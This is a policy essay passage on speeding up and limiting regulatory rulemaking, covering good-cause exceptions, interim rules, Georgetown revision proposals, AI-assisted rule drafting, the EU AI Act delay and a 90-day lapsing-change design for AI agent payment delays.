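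The differences between agencies may be more informative. According to the Cato Institute, the agency that runs Medicare typically takes just over a year to finish a rule, and the EPA's air office takes two and a half years. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, finished only four rules in the period studied, and they took a decade on average. OSHA moves carefully because it expects industry to fight its rules. A regulator of AI agents would also face wealthy opponents, so its pace would probably be closer to OSHA's than to the Medicare agency's.

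Comment periods account for little of the four-year total, and halving a 60-day period would save only a month. White House review typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. Together, that review and a 60-day comment period take less than a tenth of the four years. Much of the rest goes to drafting, analysis and answering the comments. Officials told GAO that complying with two old statutes took the most resources. One restricts how agencies collect information, and the other requires them to study the effects on small businesses.

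### The shortcuts that already exist

American agencies can skip notice and comment for "good cause", meaning the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The table lists this exception with other ways to speed up or limit a rule.

| Device | When the public comments | Main legal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Good cause alone | Afterwards or never | Evidence that ordinary procedure would do harm or serve no purpose |
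| Interim final rule | After the rule takes effect | Usually good cause, or a statute that allows it |
| Direct final rule | Before it takes effect, but an objection normally forces the agency to withdraw it | The change is uncontroversial |
| Expiry date | Depends on the rule | Being temporary does not by itself excuse a rule from comment |
| Technical annex that an agency can amend | Depends on the statute | The change stays within limits the legislature set |

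Courts read the "good cause" exception, which lets agencies issue rules without advance notice and public comment, narrowly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). An agency that claims an emergency must point to a specific harm that delay would cause. The Federal Aviation Administration met this standard when it issued helicopter safety rules after seven fatal accidents in nine months. The EPA did not when it skipped comment to relieve one manufacturer of a compliance burden. Agencies have also lost in court after waiting six to eight months to respond to a supposed emergency.

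Some of these cases suggest that the speed of AI agents would help a regulator claim good cause. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, a court let the government freeze prices without notice because a warning could have caused a rush to raise them. Another court was unconvinced when an energy regulator predicted that developers would rush to build before stricter permit rules began, because construction takes planning, while prices can change rapidly. Agents are more like prices in this respect. If a regulator gave 30 days' notice of a longer wait for payments to new payees, a criminal's agents could send thousands of payments before the change took effect. The regulator would still need evidence, because courts have twice rejected unsupported predictions that people would rush to cross the border before new asylum rules began.

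### How often agencies use the shortcuts, and how often they lose

Agencies use good cause routinely. The Congressional Research Service cites figures from GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) that imply agencies invoked it for about 27% of rules between 2003 and 2010. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers major rules, most of which have an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. Agencies issued 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, including 116 interim final rules and 12 direct final rules with no earlier proposal. The pandemic accounts for many of the rules issued without a proposal, with 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, compared with ten or fewer in an ordinary year.

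Agencies invited comments on 115 of the 116 interim rules, but 64 never led to a final rule. Some of the 64 probably didn't need one, since many of the pandemic rules governed a loan program that soon ended. But an interim rule stays in force until the agency replaces it, so a business can comment on one, never get an answer and still have to obey it. When agencies issued a final rule, they nearly always documented how they had considered the comments.

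There is no good overall figure for how often courts reject these shortcuts. The Congressional Research Service describes dozens of cases and notes that courts often cancel the rule when the agency loses, but the rules challenged in court are a poor sample of all rules issued this way. *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures* (Raso, 2019) found that agencies avoided the procedures for more than 90% of rules when a lawsuit was unlikely, and less often when the threat was greater. Even then, courts did not enforce the procedures consistently. *Judicial Review of Good Cause Determinations Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (Schneider, 2021) likewise found that courts disagree about what counts as good cause and how much to defer to the agency.

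OSHA can issue emergency standards that take effect immediately if workers face grave danger. Their record in court gives a rough success rate for one kind of fast rule. In 2021, a federal appeals court counted ten such standards in the agency's history. Opponents had challenged six, and only one of those survived.

Agencies that issue interim rules before taking comments can reduce their risk of losing in court by considering comments afterward and issuing final rules. In 2020, the Supreme Court upheld final rules that had begun this way, accepting the request for comments on the interim rules as sufficient notice. The ruling gives agencies a reason to finish the process, but it also lets them make the important decision before anyone comments.

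In *Preliminary Injunctive Regulation*, Lin (2016) argues that the EPA should use the good cause exception more often when technology changes quickly. The EPA invoked the exception nearly 900 times in 20 years, mostly to correct errors or make other minor changes. Lin proposes interim rules that preserve the status quo while the agency completes the full procedure, much as a preliminary injunction does during a lawsuit.

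The EPA's past restraint is reassuring, but agencies can also use good cause to remove protections. In April 2025, the president told agency heads to invoke it when repealing rules they consider unlawful. At least one court had already held that an agency can't skip comment just by declaring its own rule defective, because the public may have useful views on whether the rule is defective.

### The Georgetown proposal

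In a 2025 paper, Cohen and colleagues at Georgetown University propose making revision a normal part of regulation, because they argue that agencies can't expect to get a rule right the first time. Rules would provide for periodic updates, and agencies could put off answering some industry objections until a later round, when there is more evidence. Rules would not expire if an agency failed to update them, because they think automatic expiry would worsen regulatory paralysis.

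They also propose "policy sandboxes". Regulators already use sandboxes to relax rules for companies that want to try something new, but policy sandboxes would test stricter oversight. An agency would publish a plan, invite comments, and record which settings it intended to adjust and how it would judge the results. For example, it could limit how many times users can repost a message, then raise or lower the limit as it learned more.

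With this power, a regulator could require a one-hour wait for new payees at some hospitals and a four-hour wait at others, then compare losses and late deliveries. The comparison would produce much better evidence than the hypothetical fleet can.

For riskier systems, Cohen and colleagues suggest certification before release, as with drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors. A reactor's operator must also log changes to the approved design, and the regulator keeps checking that the plant runs within its license. Ongoing oversight like this would suit AI agents better than a single test before release, since an update can change how they behave. Regulators could also require features that slow users down, for instance by making social media companies replace endless scrolling with separate pages.

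An obvious objection to faster revision is that it makes agencies less accountable. A company might have to obey a rule for months before the agency answered its objection. If officials can adjust a setting in a rule without restarting the rulemaking process, people who commented on the original setting may have no say over the new one. Whoever controls the agency could also use this flexibility against political opponents.

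Cohen and colleagues warn that internal controls without public accountability can enable political overreach. Under their proposal, agencies would need authorization from Congress before experimenting, case by case or through a broader statute, and could not hand that power to private vendors or industry-dominated committees. Agencies would also have to keep records that let inspectors general reconstruct their decisions and let opponents challenge those decisions in court.

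The later paper *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) works out the role of the courts. Congress would name a threat and the values at stake, and the agency would choose indicators to monitor. If the indicators reached a worrying level, the agency would identify the companies involved, demand information and, if necessary, order changes. Companies could appeal these orders, but could challenge the choice of indicators or the demands for information only as part of such an appeal. Courts would defer to the agency's reading of the evidence if it was reasonable and the agency's response was proportionate to the threat.

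Limiting early appeals seems fair, because handing over information usually costs a company less than changing its product. Deference is harder to defend, since it would also protect an agency that eliminated a necessary delay. Cohen and colleagues partly address this by having the statute favor precaution, which would make eliminating the delay harder to justify. Their opposition to expiry dates is less convincing. They would instead make agencies responsible for updating their rules, but agencies never finalized 64 interim rules, so some would probably fail to make the updates.

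### Drafting rules and reading comments with AI

Agencies could draft rules faster without any change in the law, and the US government has tried it. In July 2025, The Washington Post reported that the administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, was using an AI tool to identify rules to repeal. At the housing department, the tool had been used to review more than 1,000 sections of regulations in under two weeks. An employee there said it made several errors, including wrongly marking existing rules as based on a misreading of the law.

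ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to write rules with Google's Gemini. Officials wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said that Gemini could write a draft in about 20 minutes. The department's general counsel told staff that rules only had to be "good enough". In a demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the regulatory text was missing.

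The time saved by drafting rules with AI is easy to overstate. If drafting takes six months of a four-year process, doing it in 20 minutes still leaves three and a half years. The savings could also disappear if a mistake led to a lawsuit. Agencies already have to explain their choices and answer significant comments, so a challenger could attack an AI-written rule on existing legal grounds. If nobody at the agency understands why the draft says what it does, the explanation will probably be poor.

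Sorting comments looks more promising. Britain's government built a tool called Consult and tested it on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, where it found nearly the same themes as officials. The government later reported that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, after which experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Reading those responses at five minutes each would take over 4,000 hours. But finding the main themes is easier than finding the one unusual objection that could decide a lawsuit.

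### How the EU postponed its own rules

The EU's AI Act already provides some of the flexibility these proposals would add. The European Commission can amend the Act's list of high-risk uses without a new law, and can adjust the computing threshold above which general-purpose models face stricter rules. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three. This process is faster than ordinary legislation but still slow compared with the speed at which agents act.

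The Commission had no such power over the Act's starting dates. Most obligations for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them were late. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay, which Parliament and the member states had to pass as a new law before the original date. Obligations for uses such as hiring now begin in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products begin in August 2028, a year later than planned.

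The Commission wanted the obligations to begin a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with later dates as a backstop. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan around but don't move if the standards are ready early.

The postponement gave companies time to comply properly, but it also delayed the requirement for a stop button and other human oversight. Because the EU changed the timetable before the obligations applied, it had no evidence of how they worked in practice. It could have started with the duties that didn't depend on the missing standards, such as keeping basic records, and learned from those.

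### A change that lapses after 90 days

A law could let an agency change a rule quickly but have the change expire automatically unless the agency confirms it. Suppose a statute delays AI agents' payments to new payees by one hour, so that people have time to stop a mistake. The statute lets an agency change the delay overnight to anything from 30 minutes to six hours, but the agency must publish its reasons and evidence at the same time. After 90 days, the delay returns to its previous length unless the agency has taken comments, answered them and confirmed the change.

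Suppose the hospital group takes three hours to stop a new fault, so with a one-hour wait it loses $48,000 each time. A four-hour wait would prevent the loss. With two faults a year, the longer wait saves $96,000 and delays nearly 1.6 million good payments by an extra three hours. It is worthwhile if the extra delay costs less than about six cents per payment.

The agency may have to guess that cost on the first night, but suppliers can give it the actual figure within weeks. If the figure is eight cents, the group and its suppliers together take a net loss of about $30,000 a year. The 90-day limit keeps that loss to about $7,400, whereas it would reach about $120,000 if undoing the change took four years.

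The design protects reasonably well against rash decisions. Officials can still act in a panic, but only within the statutory range, and they must decide again after the panic has passed. The design also produces evidence from actual use, which an ordinary proposal can't, though perhaps not enough. At two faults a year, the hospital group has only about a 39% chance of seeing even one in 90 days. The agency would need to collect data from many organizations, and it still might not learn much about rare disasters.

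People affected by the change get a hearing only after it takes effect. By then they may have better information from living with it, but officials who have publicly defended the change may be reluctant to reverse it. The expiry date helps because the change ends if the agency does nothing, whereas an interim final rule stays in force.

The design's biggest weakness is that it does too little to protect people from surprise. Overnight changes favor companies with the best software, just as Madison feared that frequent new laws would favor the rich and well informed. The fixed range reduces this problem, because a small hospital can set up its payment system once to handle any wait up to six hours. The agency could also send each new setting directly to banks, so their customers wouldn't have to watch for it. Limiting changes to one a month, except in emergencies, would make planning easier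 still.

The last purpose of delay is to let legislators, courts and the public oversee officials. An agency could evade the 90-day limit by letting a change lapse on day 90 and reissuing it on day 91. A bill introduced in an earlier Congress would have made interim rules expire after 180 days, but an agency could have avoided that just by starting the ordinary process. The 90-day law should require the agency to finish that process, and should bar it from reissuing a lapsed change without new evidence.

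Finishing in 90 days would be difficult under current practice. A 30-day comment period followed by the typical White House review would take about 105 days, not counting time to answer the comments. The review would have to happen during the comment period or not at all. The rulemaking would at least be much narrower than most, because Congress would already have settled the purpose, the range and who must comply.

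A useful protection could still lapse because the agency was too slow. In June 2021, OSHA issued emergency pandemic rules for health care workers and had six months to replace them with permanent ones. It could not finish in time and withdrew most of the emergency rules that December, as Omicron was spreading. To prevent this, the statute could allow one 90-day extension if an independent official found that the danger continued and the agency had already published its answers to the main objections.

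Shortening a wait can expose people to irreversible losses, so the agency should usually have to take comments before reducing it below the original hour. But a longer wait can also cause harm, for instance by delaying payment for a scarce drug. The agency should therefore be free to cancel its own increase overnight, and to exempt a specific kind of urgent payment while it hears from the people affected.
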